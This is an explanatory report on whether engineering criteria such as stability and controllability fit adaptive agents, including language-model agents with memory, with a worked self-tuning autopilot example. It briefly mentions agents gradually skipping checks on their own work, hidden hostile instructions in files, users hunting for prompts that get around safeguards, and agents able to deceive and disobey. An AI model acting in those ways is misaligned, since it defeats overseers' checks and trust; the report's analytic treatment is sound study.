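# Whether Stability, Controllability and Optimality Apply to Complex Adaptive Agents

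## How engineers specify and control a system, and what makes an agent adaptive

Control engineers make machines and processes behave as their owners require, from aircraft autopilots to home heating. They judge a system by whether it is stable, controllable, predictable and, ideally, optimal. An adaptive agent is a system that pursues goals and changes its behaviour as a result of what happens to it. Animals, trading firms and some computer programs are examples. In *Complex Engineered Systems* (2006), the complex-systems researchers Braha, Minai and Bar-Yam questioned whether the engineers' criteria fit such systems, and Minai has since extended the doubt to artificial intelligence. Their argument, which this report calls the critique, is that these criteria and the usual routine of designing, testing and controlling do not apply to complex agents that keep changing after they are built.

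To weigh the critique one has to know what that routine looks like where it works. A thermostat will do.

### The classical engineering process

Engineers begin with a specification, a written statement of what the device must do and under what conditions. A thermostat's specification might require it to keep the room within about half a degree of the chosen temperature whenever the air outside is between −10 and 15 °C. The designer then picks a thermometer, a gas valve and a rule for opening the valve when the room is half a degree too cold and shutting it when the room is half a degree too warm. Without a gap between the two thresholds, the valve would constantly open and shut. Engineers install a prototype in a test house, let cold air in and log the temperature for some weeks. If the temperatures meet the specification, the factory makes a hundred thousand copies.

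The manufacturer infers that every copy will behave as the prototype did, because each has the same parts and follows the same rule. It therefore doesn't test each copy in the home where it will hang. Parts wear, but engineers know roughly how fast a spring or a contact wears and can allow for it. The classical engineering process is to specify, design and test a device, then copy what passed. The copying step depends on the rule inside the device not changing.

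Homes differ, and the designer of a heating system has seen almost none of the homes it will heat. Feedback, which means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to decide the next input, makes up for much of this ignorance. Peet's university lectures, *Control Systems*, treat home heating as a more abstract version of someone adjusting a shower. The thermostat compares the sensed temperature with the desired one and uses the difference, called the error, to control the gas valve, with the aim of driving the error to zero. The shower also illustrates the standard danger of feedback, since turning the knob too fast can take the water straight from too cold to too hot.

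### State, input, disturbance and model

Engineers reason about such a loop with a model, a mathematical representation of the system that they can question in place of the real thing. FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, a companion page to a control textbook, adds that the choice of model depends on the questions one wants to ask. At the centre of most models is the state: the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines how the system will behave. One line of notation covers the idea:

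x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state, u is the input the controller chooses, w is the uncontrolled disturbance, and f is the rule that gives the next state from their current values. In the heating example, x is the room temperature, u is the valve setting (open or shut), and w is the weather's effect on the house.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step lasts ten minutes, the air outside is at 0 °C, and the house loses one per cent of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature at every step, while the furnace adds 0.7 degrees per step when its valve is open. At 20 °C the room then cools by 0.2 degrees per step with the furnace off and warms by 0.5 with it on. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, plots the same pattern of slow cooling and faster warming for a well-insulated house. To keep the room near 20 °C, the furnace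 has to burn for about 20 minutes in every 70. If wind doubles the heat loss, it has to burn for about 40 minutes in every 70, and the thermostat makes it do so without any information about wind.

In this example, the state must include more than the temperature. When the thermometer reads 20 °C, whether the next reading is higher or lower depends on whether the furnace is already burning, because the rule changes the valve only at the two thresholds. The state of the house and thermostat together therefore has two entries, the temperature and the position of the valve. Once both are known, the rest of the history does not improve the forecast.

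The four criteria are requirements for a system of this form. The system is stable if a small disturbance, such as a door left open for a minute, causes only a small or vanishing departure from the intended temperature. It is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A room with only a furnace is not controllable in July, because no valve setting can cool it below the outdoor temperature. A rule for choosing inputs is optimal if it scores best among all available rules on a stated objective, such as burning the least gas. Anyone who wants an optimal rule must therefore supply a model and a list of constraints as well as the objective, as Boedecker and Diehl teach in *Systems and Simulation*. The system is predictable if a person who has the model and the present state can forecast what it will do to within a stated error.

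### Complicated and complex

The same process works for systems with many more parts than a thermostat. Ottino, an engineer at Northwestern University, used a watch to illustrate this in *Engineering complex systems*, an essay published in *Nature* in 2004. The most elaborate mechanical watches have about a thousand parts, but a watchmaker can understand each one in isolation and reassemble the watch from the pieces. However, "complicated systems do not adapt", so one key defect may stop the watch, which will not rearrange itself to get around the fault.

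Ottino reserved the word complex for systems whose hallmarks are adaptation, self-organisation and emergence. Self-organisation means that structure forms without anyone imposing it. Emergence, for Ottino, means that the system displays organisation although no central authority organises it. Ottino's examples are metabolic pathways, ecosystems, the web and the US power grid. Engineers may have developed the grid's components, but they did not plan how those components came to be connected. Studying the pieces of such a system separately does not necessarily give a clue to how the whole behaves.

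Whether anybody planned a system is a separate question from whether its parts explain the whole. The parts of a planned system can fail to explain its behavior, and engineers may still be able to control some aspects of a system nobody planned. Complexity and engineering also coexist in the power grid, which operators keep running hour by hour with the same kind of feedback that regulates a home's heating. Ottino finds common ground between the two fields in the study of robustness and failure, and asks whether engineers could design systems that design themselves.

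The book series that includes Braha and colleagues' volume defines complex systems as systems of many interacting parts that can generate a new kind of collective behaviour through self-organisation. In a complex adaptive system, the parts also adjust to one another and to their surroundings, so the whole changes over time. In a market, the usual example, each trader revises bids in response to what other traders do, and the resulting prices give all of them new reasons to revise.

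A complex adaptive system differs from an adaptive agent. An ecosystem is a complex adaptive system, but it has no goal of its own. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up is a simple adaptive agent, with few parts, all of them well understood. The critique concerns agents that are both complex and adaptive, and an objection that holds for one of these properties may not hold for the other.

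### Reacting and adapting

An ordinary thermostat changes what it does throughout the day, but people don't usually call it adaptive. In a section of *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (Sawicki, Berner and colleagues, 2023), the mathematician Serhiy Yanchuk distinguishes a system's function, the quantities that vary as it runs, from its structure, the connections that shape how those quantities vary. The structure stays constant in a non-adaptive system, but in an adaptive one it changes in a way that depends on what the system has been doing. The standard example is nerve cells whose connections strengthen when they fire together.

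On this account, the learning thermostat is adaptive because its rule changes with experience, while the ordinary thermostat only reacts. In another section of the same article, Nuria Brede and Nicola Botta point out that researchers disagree about what should be called adaptive. A 1992 paper by Sutton, Barto and Williams applied the term to the method of control, while others apply it to the system under control. The first usage is more natural for the learning thermostat, since the house it heats has not changed. In an animal, it is much harder to separate the method of control from the system being controlled.

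An adaptive system can always be described in the engineer's notation by including its structure in the state. The enlarged state lists every connection alongside every other quantity and obeys a single rule of the form given above. This makes the model larger and requires knowing the rule by which the structure changes. Yanchuk notes that a network of N nodes has N² possible connections, so a model with one quantity for each of 100 nodes grows from 100 quantities to 10,100. Analysts usually assume that structure changes far more slowly than function, which lets them hold the structure fixed while they study the function. Igor Franović, also writing in Sawicki and colleagues, warns that in some simulations with intermediate rates of adaptation, the behaviour departs substantially from what this assumption predicts.

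### Four ways an agent can change

The agents in the recent dispute are mostly built on language models. A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Its weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and its context is the text it is given at a particular moment. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the context for the next step. One example is an agent that repairs faults in one company's software.

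An agent can change within a task without any change to its weights. When it runs a test that fails, the error message enters its context, and its second attempt differs from the first. Such change may end with the task. For example, according to *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes comments on its own failed attempts, helps with retries of the same task but carries nothing over to the next.

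An agent can change across tasks through a memory. For example, it saves a note that certain tests need a network connection, and a week later the surrounding software puts that note back into the context. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) rightly argues that the record has to shape later behaviour, not just be kept as a log. While the model stays frozen, the record can do this only through the context, and *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) takes this limit as its starting point.

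A model can improve by keeping written notes, even when its weights are frozen. In *Decoupling Memory from Context*, Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026) gave a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, two kinds of written memory and had it build up notes from practice questions in financial reasoning. On one set of questions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 81% with the first kind of memory and to 85% with the second. On another set, the first kind brought no gain and the second added only three points, so the benefit depends a good deal on the task. Notes can also do harm. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, describes models bringing stored notes into conversations where they don't belong, though newer models do this less often.

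Further training, the third way, changes the weights themselves. It is costly and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as the model learns new ones. One popular workaround is to freeze the existing weights and train a thin layer of extra weights on top, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares to a sticky note in a cookbook. Changes to the weights are also harder to repair. An operator can delete a stored document that taught an agent something harmful, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove the harm from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

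*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares adapting an agent through its context with also adapting its weights, using 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. The agent attempted the tasks one after another and was scored on each before it could learn from it. Without adaptation, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best variant that kept past attempts in context and left the weights frozen reached 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour attempts that scored above their group's average, raised this to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the weights, though the model was small and the tasks within each environment were similar by design, which favours any method that reuses experience.

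The agent with a full context looked fewer things up, which saved time, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the task and checking its own work. Training the weights as well partly restored those habits. Nobody had specified that the agent should skip these steps; it gradually began skipping them as it gathered experience.

The fourth way is selection. Someone produces variants, scores them and keeps the better ones, so the population can change even if no individual agent does. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts such population-based methods as one of the field's main families of technique. The variants may differ in their weights or only in their instructions. A company also practises selection when it releases one version of a model and retires another.

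Once its developer has fixed the weights, a language-model agent of late 2026 normally changes in the first of these ways, and also in the second if its operator has given it a memory. Farhat and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that deployed agents "largely remain static" in their parameters. Developers mostly do the training and selection between versions. Some research systems already go further. *ENGRAM* (2026), for example, updates both an agent's weights and its memory from experience. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, another LessWrong essay, argues that agents may begin updating their weights during use sooner than expected, and that this would disrupt safety research that assumes frozen weights.

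An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen. In the notation above, freezing the weights fixes f, but the agent's memory is part of the state x and keeps growing. Two copies of one agent, installed at two firms on the same day, will hold different notes after a month and may respond differently to the same request. The thermostat's makers did not have this problem, because each thermostat's state is just a temperature and a valve position, and they had tested the full range of both.

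## The argument that engineering criteria do not fit adaptive agents

Researchers in complex systems have argued that engineers' criteria for acceptable work, such as stability and controllability, do not fit adaptive agents. This is a stronger objection than saying that two copies of an agent can diverge within a month, which an engineer can tolerate if both still do acceptable work. The researchers developed this position over about twenty years, and they have not all meant the same thing by it.

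### From complexity research to AI

Ottino's 2004 essay describes a "conceptual conflict" between engineering and complex systems. Engineers, Ottino says, want convergence, an optimum design and consistent operation, and they do not leave systems alone. Even a design that evolved through many rounds of decisions stops adapting once they finish it. But Ottino does not reject the engineers' criteria. Many systems organise themselves into a state of optimum performance that also carries a risk of ruin, and Ottino cites work arguing that this risk could be removed with a minor loss of performance. This applies ordinary engineering judgement about optimality and risk to systems that nobody designed.

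Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam went further in the opening chapter of *Complex Engineered Systems* (2006). They compare a microprocessor, which works because engineers put every component in its place, with the US economy, which works although nobody designed it or fully understands it. Classical engineers, they argue, think of a product as a tool and therefore prize "stability, predictability, reliability, transparency, controllability, and—ideally—optimality". A complex system owes its structure to a history of evolution. They conclude that this history, which suits the system to changing surroundings, also means that the usual criteria of quality and correctness "do not apply". John Doyle and colleagues dispute the evolutionary account for the internet, whose structure they explain as a product of optimisation.

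In the chapter, a system is stable if its performance is insensitive to variations that someone specified beforehand. It is reliable if it performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time, and transparent if people can describe all its structures and processes explicitly. It is controllable if people can control it and its design directly. Control engineers define controllability mathematically, and the chapter does not claim that controllability in their sense fails to apply. The chapter does not define optimality.

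The chapter's most persuasive passage compares how people judge appliances with how they judge adaptive agents. The owner of a dishwasher asks how long it will keep working as it did when new, but nobody judges an employee, a pet or a society that way. An employee who did exactly the same things after five years as in her first week would be a disappointment.

Later writers repeated the claim with little change. In *The Complexification of Engineering*, Maldonado and Gómez Cruz (2011) wrote that complex engineered systems are no longer "defined by stability, predictability, reliability and control", and proposed robustness in place of stability. But they define robustness as the ability to maintain specified features despite internal or external turbulence, which is close to what many engineers already mean by stability.

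Krakauer's *Emergent Engineering* (2019) presents the conflict most systematically, comparing five axioms of classical engineering with five properties of complex systems such as immune systems and economies.

| Axiom of classical engineering | Property of complex systems |
|---|---|
| Design from well-understood principles that hold for the parts alone and together | Few general principles exist for adaptive parts, and new properties appear in the aggregate |
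| Use components as nearly free of faults as possible | Components often fail, and the whole gets by through averaging |
| Eliminate uncertainty and narrow what each component can do | Uncertainty is large, and components have wide, poorly understood repertoires |
| Keep the system in linear ranges, where effects are proportional to causes | Most evolved systems are nonlinear and often close to tipping points |
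| Reduce noise and adaptability in the components | Learning and adaptation never stop |

Krakauer infers that classical engineering cannot predict and control such systems, and cites the historical record as support. The Apollo programme reached the moon for $25.4 billion. Research in the "war on cancer" has cost around $100 billion since 1971, and biomedical engineering has lengthened lives by only a few per cent. The comparison is suggestive, but cancer may be a harder problem than a moon landing under any axioms. The axioms are also rules for designers, and a device can break one and still meet the criteria. An ordinary thermostat breaks the axiom about linear ranges, because its valve is either fully open or fully shut, yet it keeps the room within half a degree of the set temperature.

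The argument had reached AI safety by 2018. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) wrote that AI techniques were already approaching the complexity of complex adaptive systems. They held that this limits the feasibility of controllability analysis and reachability analysis (working out every state a system could get into). They proposed treating misbehaviour in AI like a mental disorder, by diagnosing it and then retraining the agent or adjusting its reward signals. They also warned that a repair such as deleting a series of harmful experiences from an agent's memory may cause behaviour worse than the original fault. The paper contains no experiment, and they still list control theory as a useful tool.

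In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar case about neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units and include language models. He classed them as complex adaptive systems and drew lessons from other such systems. For example, a highway built to relieve traffic can draw enough new drivers to make congestion worse, and a predator brought into a park to control an invasive species can eat native species too. Steinhardt argued that three standard engineering tools (reliable parts, modules that can be tested separately, and spare components) help less than one would hope. Spare components may even do harm, because networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder for researchers to work out what the network is doing.

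Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, extends the 2006 argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of competence found in animals and people. Minai argues that any AGI agent will be a complex adaptive system in a complex environment. It will keep learning and interacting with people and other agents, so "factory settings and tests will be no guarantee of future behavior". Minai therefore asks only for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

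### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out as a list of premises. Put together from their texts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The engineering criteria presuppose that somebody has specified the system's tasks and surroundings in advance.
2. Complex adaptive agents face tasks and surroundings that nobody can specify in advance.
3. Such agents also alter their own structure as they run, so the agent that acts next year is not the one that engineers tested.
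4. An agent cannot be generally useful without this openness and self-alteration, so engineers cannot design them away.
5. Therefore the engineering criteria do not apply to complex adaptive agents.

The statement about presupposition comes from the 2006 chapter, which builds it into the definitions of stability and reliability. The chapter is also the main source for the claim about self-alteration. According to the chapter, complex systems change their fundamental structures and processes, as well as their parameters, while in operation. The claim about usefulness appears there in a single sentence, which says that only complex systems can perform complex tasks. Minai later explained this claim at length.

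The fourth premise is needed because an engineer could otherwise accept the rest of the argument and reply that one should build agents that do not change. The premise implies that such agents would be of little use.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Someone who accepts all four could still hold that engineers should restate the criteria so that they no longer depend on a full specification. The argument also needs the assumption that no such restatement is possible, or that the restated criteria would no longer deserve their old names. None of the texts defends this assumption, and it may well hold for some criteria but not others.

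### What "does not apply" can mean

The phrase "does not apply" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence. One example is the claim that stability does not apply to the agent that repairs software faults for one company.

The claim might mean that it makes no sense to call the agent stable or unstable. Philosophers call this sort of error a category mistake, a term from Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind*, he describes a concept's category as the set of ways in which one may legitimately operate with it. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is, as if it were another building rather than the way in which they are all organised. In another example, from *Descartes' myth* (Ryle 1949), John Doe may be a friend or an enemy of Richard Roe but can be neither to the Average Taxpayer. Ryle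 was most interested in people who use a concept perfectly well in familiar situations and then apply it where it does not belong, which is what engineers do, according to the critique.

Ryle thought category mistakes were meaningless, but the philosopher Ofra Magidor disagrees. "Jane dreamt that the number two is green" makes sense, and it is hard to see how it could if "the number two is green" meant nothing. Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Category Mistakes*, discusses several accounts of what is wrong with such sentences. On the account Magidor favours, they have a presupposition that fails. Calling something green presupposes that it has a colour, and numbers have none. This account provides two tests that are useful here.

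One way to test whether a criterion applies to something is to deny that the thing meets it and see whether the denial makes sense. "The number two isn't green" is as odd as "the number two is green", because both assume that the number has a colour. But "this agent isn't stable" makes sense as a warning, and critics of engineering give such warnings themselves. The 2006 chapter says that complex systems have to cope with "poor controllability", which treats controllability as something a system can have little of. It also lists reliability, one of the criteria that are supposed not to apply, among the strengths of complex systems.

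The other test is to look for what a speaker assumes by using the word. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Category Mistakes*, a review of Magidor's book on the subject, suggests imagining a listener who interrupts with "hey, wait a minute". If someone calls a forest optimal, the listener may fairly object that she had no idea it had an objective. If someone calls the repair agent stable, she may ask what behaviour was intended and what counts as a disturbance. Its owner can answer both. The intended behaviour might be that at least nine in ten repairs pass the company's tests, and the disturbance might be a misleading note in the agent's memory.

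Sometimes people have to define what a word means in a new field before they can use it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mathematician who tells a listener that polynomials, and not only numbers, can be prime. "This polynomial is prime" makes sense because mathematicians have defined what it is for a polynomial to have factors. To show that stability is meaningless for adaptive agents, a critic would have to show that nobody can give "stable" a similar definition for them. One workable definition, under which some adaptive agents are stable and others unstable, would refute the claim.

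On the second reading, the claim is false of the agent because the agent has an intended behaviour and small disturbances drive it away from that behaviour. This can be checked by proof or experiment. A tester could plant one misleading note in the agent's memory and track whether errors die away or multiply over the following month. If they multiplied, that agent would be unstable under that disturbance. The result would provide little evidence about other agents, and an engineer would probably treat the instability as a fault to repair.

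A third possibility is that nobody can find out whether the agent is stable. Suppose it has thirty notes, and any combination of them may be in its context for a given task. There are about a billion combinations, so a tester who tried one per second would need 34 years. That rules out checking every case, but mathematicians prove things about all the whole numbers without checking each one. A critic would therefore also have to show that no proof can cover all the cases together, and failed attempts to find one show only that the question is hard. Behzadan and colleagues make a weaker claim of this kind. They say that complexity limits formal analysis, but not that it makes analysis impossible.

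Finally, stability might be the wrong goal. Krakauer takes this view of ideals such as perfect stability and total security, and would have people give them up and accept a good deal of uncertainty. Testing it would mean comparing agents held to the criterion with agents free of it to see which did better work. In the trial by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues described earlier, which comes close to this comparison, the agent that could learn from past attempts did far better than the one that could not. Holding an agent's behaviour constant can therefore make its work worse. However, a system can be stable while its behaviour changes. A thermostat keeps opening and shutting its valve to hold the temperature steady, and an agent might likewise need to keep changing its methods for its repairs to stay good.

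The four readings do not combine into a single objection. If it makes no sense to call an agent stable, then it cannot be false that it is stable, nor a bad idea to want it to be. If experiments have shown an agent to be unstable, then it is possible to find out whether it is stable. Someone who argues that nobody can establish stability and concludes that engineers should stop asking for it has switched from one objection to another.

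### How well the premises hold up

The premise about specification is true of the definitions in the 2006 chapter, but less true of the definitions engineers use. A designer has to say how large a disturbance may be but not where it comes from, and much of engineering handles unforeseen disturbances this way. In the previous section's example house, the furnace can add heat at three and a half times the usual rate of loss, so the thermostat can hold the temperature against any loss below that rate, whether the cause is wind, an open window or something the designer never considered.

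The critics have a stronger case when the disturbances have no common measure. Heat losses can all be measured in degrees, but no single unit covers a misleading error message, a colleague's ambiguous request and a hostile instruction hidden in a file, so it is hard to say what it would mean for their total to stay below some limit. Minai adds that nobody can specify an objective completely enough to exclude every harmful way of achieving it.

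How open an agent's surroundings are depends on its task, and the 2006 chapter is more moderate on this point than its slogan. It accepts that the classical process may be ideal for foreseeable tasks in a bounded environment, and predicts that engineers will keep designing cars and aircraft that way. It also supports classical methods for the components of complex systems, as long as the components are not too complex themselves. The learning thermostat has a bounded task, so the chapter gives no reason not to judge it by the classical criteria. The critique is aimed at agents with open-ended tasks, and many adaptive agents do not have such tasks.

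The previous section showed that an engineer can model an agent that alters its own structure by including the structure in the state, though this makes the model much larger. The 2006 paper would probably object that this covers only the adjustment of parameters, which it calls superficial. However, the line between parameters and structure is not sharp. In a network, a connection of strength zero is the same as no connection, so a learning rule that raises the strength from zero changes the structure by changing a parameter. The objection is stronger for an agent that writes new programs for its own use. An engineer can still treat the text of those programs as part of the state, but it is unclear what would count as a small disturbance, since changing a single character may have no effect or may stop the program from working.

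Minai supports the premise about usefulness by distinguishing safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from thirteen performance attributes, including autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. The performance attributes let an agent solve hard problems, but they also let it deceive and disobey. Minai goes too far in claiming that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all thirteen to make good choices and work without constant instructions. One of the thirteen is exceptional capability to do things that humans cannot do, which human waiters work without. The trial with the 109 tasks did show that agents that can adapt do better at many jobs than agents that cannot, so holding an agent fixed sacrifices some performance, but this does not show that a fixed agent is useless.

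One critic called Steinhardt's thesis partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they have trouble understanding it, and they naturally find it hard to control what they do not understand. Steinhardt's definition avoids this objection, since it mentions only many components that adapt to their environment and evolve together. But he also names emergence as a hallmark of such systems and explains it as behaviour that one cannot easily reduce to what happens at smaller scales, so his account does partly depend on difficulty of understanding. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) instead says that a system has emergent properties when a few higher-level variables can stand in for a mass of detailed mechanism. Emergence in this sense helps engineers, which is nearly the opposite of Steinhardt's conclusion. A thermostat, for example,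 can work only because room temperature stands in for the motion of all the molecules in the air.

The same critic noticed that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single attempt at control, such as a city building a highway or a central bank cutting rates and setting off a bubble. A single attempt can make a system look harder to control than it is. A central bank can raise rates again when it sees prices rising too fast, so its record over many decisions is a fairer test. The objection is a good one wherever people can measure the result and try again. It does not apply to the park, which cannot easily remove the predator it introduced.

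### Whether current AI systems are complex adaptive systems

Even a sound argument about complex adaptive agents applies to present-day AI only if present-day AI belongs to that class, and the critics disagree about whether it does. Steinhardt included neural networks without reservation. The 2006 paper had excluded most of them because engineers train them first and use them afterwards, so they have stopped adapting by the time they are used. In 2025 Minai still described language models as passive and reserved the term for future AGI agents.

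Both sides are partly right, because the answer changes over the life of a system. During training, a language model fits the definition of a complex adaptive system fairly well, since each of its billions of weights changes in response to the others. Once the developer freezes the weights, they still interact but no longer adjust. An agent with a growing memory still adapts, but the changes occur in its stored notes rather than in the model's weights.

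Some of the evidence for a stronger answer is weaker than it looks. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists features that language models share with complex adaptive systems, including organisation at several levels and abilities that appear only above a certain size. It compares the sudden appearance of these abilities to a phase transition, such as water freezing. But researchers observe this change by comparing small models with large ones. No single model in use goes through the transition, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a deployed model to change suddenly. The paper also notes that models seem to adapt to changing contexts, but a model with frozen weights and no memory only reacts to them, as an ordinary thermostat reacts to temperature.

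Steinhardt anticipated a similar objection, that the units of a network are not adaptive agents in the way that drivers or animals are. He speculated that groups of units might come to act as agents within the network, much as a compulsion can seem to defend itself within a person's mind. He also replied that a deployed model has users who adapt, whatever happens inside the network. Some users look for prompts that make a chatbot do something new, which puts it in situations unlike those its developers prepared for. They also have a reason to get around any safeguard the developers add. If writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce than others, that style may spread, and its advantage will grow if developers train the next models on the resulting text. The model, its users and its developers together form a complex adaptive system even when the model's weights stay fixed.

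Steinhardt granted in 2023 that the worst problems of complex adaptive systems, resistance to change and goals that nobody intended, were not yet common in neural networks. His reply about users is still the best reason to take the critique seriously for models with frozen weights, but it shifts the critique from the model alone to the model together with its users. A developer can still learn a good deal about the model as a component from the classical process, since every copy has the same weights. Similarly, a car manufacturer can test the brakes on a prototype and expect every car of the same design to stop as it did, but the test will not reveal how much traffic a new highway will attract.

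## Stability when the system keeps changing itself

Stability has the oldest exact definition of the engineers' four criteria. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published it in 1892, and control engineers still use it. Because the definition is exact, we can test the critique by hand on a small controller that alters itself as it runs, before turning to aircraft and language models.

### What the definitions require

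A ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl illustrates three related definitions. Without friction, a nudged ball rolls back and forth forever, but it stays within any chosen distance of the bottom if the nudge is gentle enough. This is Lyapunov stability: for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the intended state never strays further than ε from it. With friction, the ball also comes back to rest at the bottom, which makes the state asymptotically stable. The third definition, bounded response, covers disturbances that never stop, such as constant shaking of the bowl. It requires that any limit on the size of the disturbance implies some limit on how far the system strays.

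These definitions require a state, a measure of distance between states, and a law of motion that gives the next state from the present one. The intended behaviour can be a single state, a path or a set of acceptable states, as long as one can measure the distance to it. The definitions apply even if nobody designed the system or listed the causes of disturbance. They also apply if the system's rule changes, because a learning rule is part of the law of motion. Engineers who build adaptive controllers take this for granted. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, reviews Lyapunov's theory before introducing any controller that adapts.

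The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished engineering resilience, which is how fast a system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance, from ecological resilience, which is how much disturbance it can absorb before it changes to a different regime. A clear shallow lake may recover within days from mud stirred up by a storm and still be close to the level of fertiliser run-off that would turn it permanently green. Lyapunov's definition of stability concerns small disturbances, so it does not specify how large a disturbance the system can survive.

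### A controller that tunes itself

Suppose an aircraft is so badly balanced that an error of x degrees in the angle of its nose grows at a rate of ax degrees per second. An autopilot measures the error and applies a correction u in the opposite direction. It has no information about how unbalanced the aircraft is, so it begins with no correction and strengthens it for as long as any error remains:

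x′ = ax + u

u = −kx

k′ = γx²

The dash marks a rate of change per second. The strength of the correction is k, which engineers call the gain, and γ sets how fast the autopilot learns. If the gain were fixed, the error would die away whenever k was greater than a. Here the gain changes, so the state has two variables, x and k. These correspond to what Yanchuk, in Sawicki and colleagues, calls function and structure, and the third equation describes how the structure changes.

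Lyapunov's method is to look for a quantity V that behaves like the energy of the ball in the bowl: it is positive away from the target and never rises as the system runs. For the autopilot, one such quantity is

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/2γ

where k* is any number greater than a. Its rate of change follows from the three equations:

V′ = x(a − k)x + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The terms containing k cancel, and what remains is never positive. V therefore cannot rise, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. The gain k can only increase, because x² is never negative, and since it is bounded it must level off. Its total increase is γ times the accumulated square of the error, so that accumulated square is finite. Because the error also cannot jump abruptly, it must fade to zero, by Barbalat's lemma. The autopilot uses neither a nor k*, so the proof covers every aircraft of this form, however unbalanced.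 It also covers the autopilot's whole working life, even though the rule it follows changes during that time.

With a = γ = 1, an initial error of one degree and an initial gain of zero, the error x and the gain k move along the circle x² + (k − 1)² = 2. The error grows until the gain reaches 1, peaking at 1.41 degrees after about 0.6 seconds, and falls below a hundredth of a degree within five seconds of the start. The gain settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

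The proof guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but not that it stays small until then. If the autopilot starts with zero gain and an error of 0.01 degrees, the error grows to one degree before it dies away. However small the initial error is, it grows to at least one degree, so the aircraft is not stable in Lyapunov's sense at zero gain. If the autopilot has already learned a gain of 2, the aircraft is stable in this sense, and an error of 0.01 degrees just shrinks. A learning system's stability can therefore depend on how much it has already learned.

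### Improving until it fails

If a steady wind also pushes the nose by one degree per second, the error follows 1/(k − 1) instead of fading to zero. Because the error never reaches zero, the gain never stops rising. Putting this error into the learning rule gives k′ ≈ 1/(k − 1)², so the gain climbs roughly as 1 plus the cube root of 3t. The old proof no longer holds, because the wind adds a term x to V′ that outweighs the other term when the error is small. But this does no harm yet, since the error keeps shrinking and the gain rises more and more slowly.

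Finally, suppose each correction takes effect a tenth of a second late. A strong correction based on an old measurement overshoots, as when someone turns a shower knob too fast. With a fixed gain k, the loop is stable only up to k = 15.08. (At the limit, the nose swings at a frequency ω satisfying tan(0.1ω) = ω, and k = √(1 + ω²).) The table shows the autopilot's gain rising towards that limit. In each row, the last two columns describe how the loop would respond if the gain stopped rising at that moment.

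| Time (seconds) | Gain | Error (degrees) | Rate at which a new disturbance dies away (per second) | Longest delay the loop could tolerate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 10.7 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.14 |
| 925 | 15.1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.10 |

After about 925 seconds (15 minutes), the gain passes the limit. Any ripple in the nose's angle then grows with each swing instead of dying out. Larger swings raise the gain faster, which in turn makes the swings grow faster. Someone who judged the autopilot by its error would have seen it improve until just before it failed.

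The last two columns correspond to Holling's two kinds of resilience, with extra delay as the disturbance to absorb. Both get worse while the error improves. An engineer who watched the gain, or who nudged the aircraft from time to time and measured how fast it recovered, would have had several minutes' warning.

A designer who knows enough can fix this simply by capping the gain. With a cap of 10, the autopilot reaches the limit after about four minutes and then holds the error at 0.11 degrees indefinitely. It is 0.04 degrees less accurate than it would be without the cap, but it can tolerate delays of up to 0.15 seconds. But to choose the cap, the designer must know roughly how long the delay can be and how unbalanced the aircraft is, which is some of the knowledge that self-tuning was supposed to make unnecessary.

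### The dispute over the proofs

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive control algorithms stable, on the assumption that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the machine under control. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) argued that no real machine meets this assumption, because every machine has fast internal motions that the designer's model omits and is subject to outside disturbances.

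They simulated a machine with one slow mode of response and two fast, heavily damped modes, using a controller that assumed only the slow one existed. In one run, with a target of zero and a constant disturbance, the output settled a small distance from the target for a long time while one of the controller's gains kept rising, until the system became unstable. A disturbance that rose and fell had the same effect at every frequency they tried. Weakening the disturbance only delayed the failure, because the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that still reached the output. The same relationship applies to the autopilot above, so half the wind would let it fly for about an hour instead of 15 minutes.

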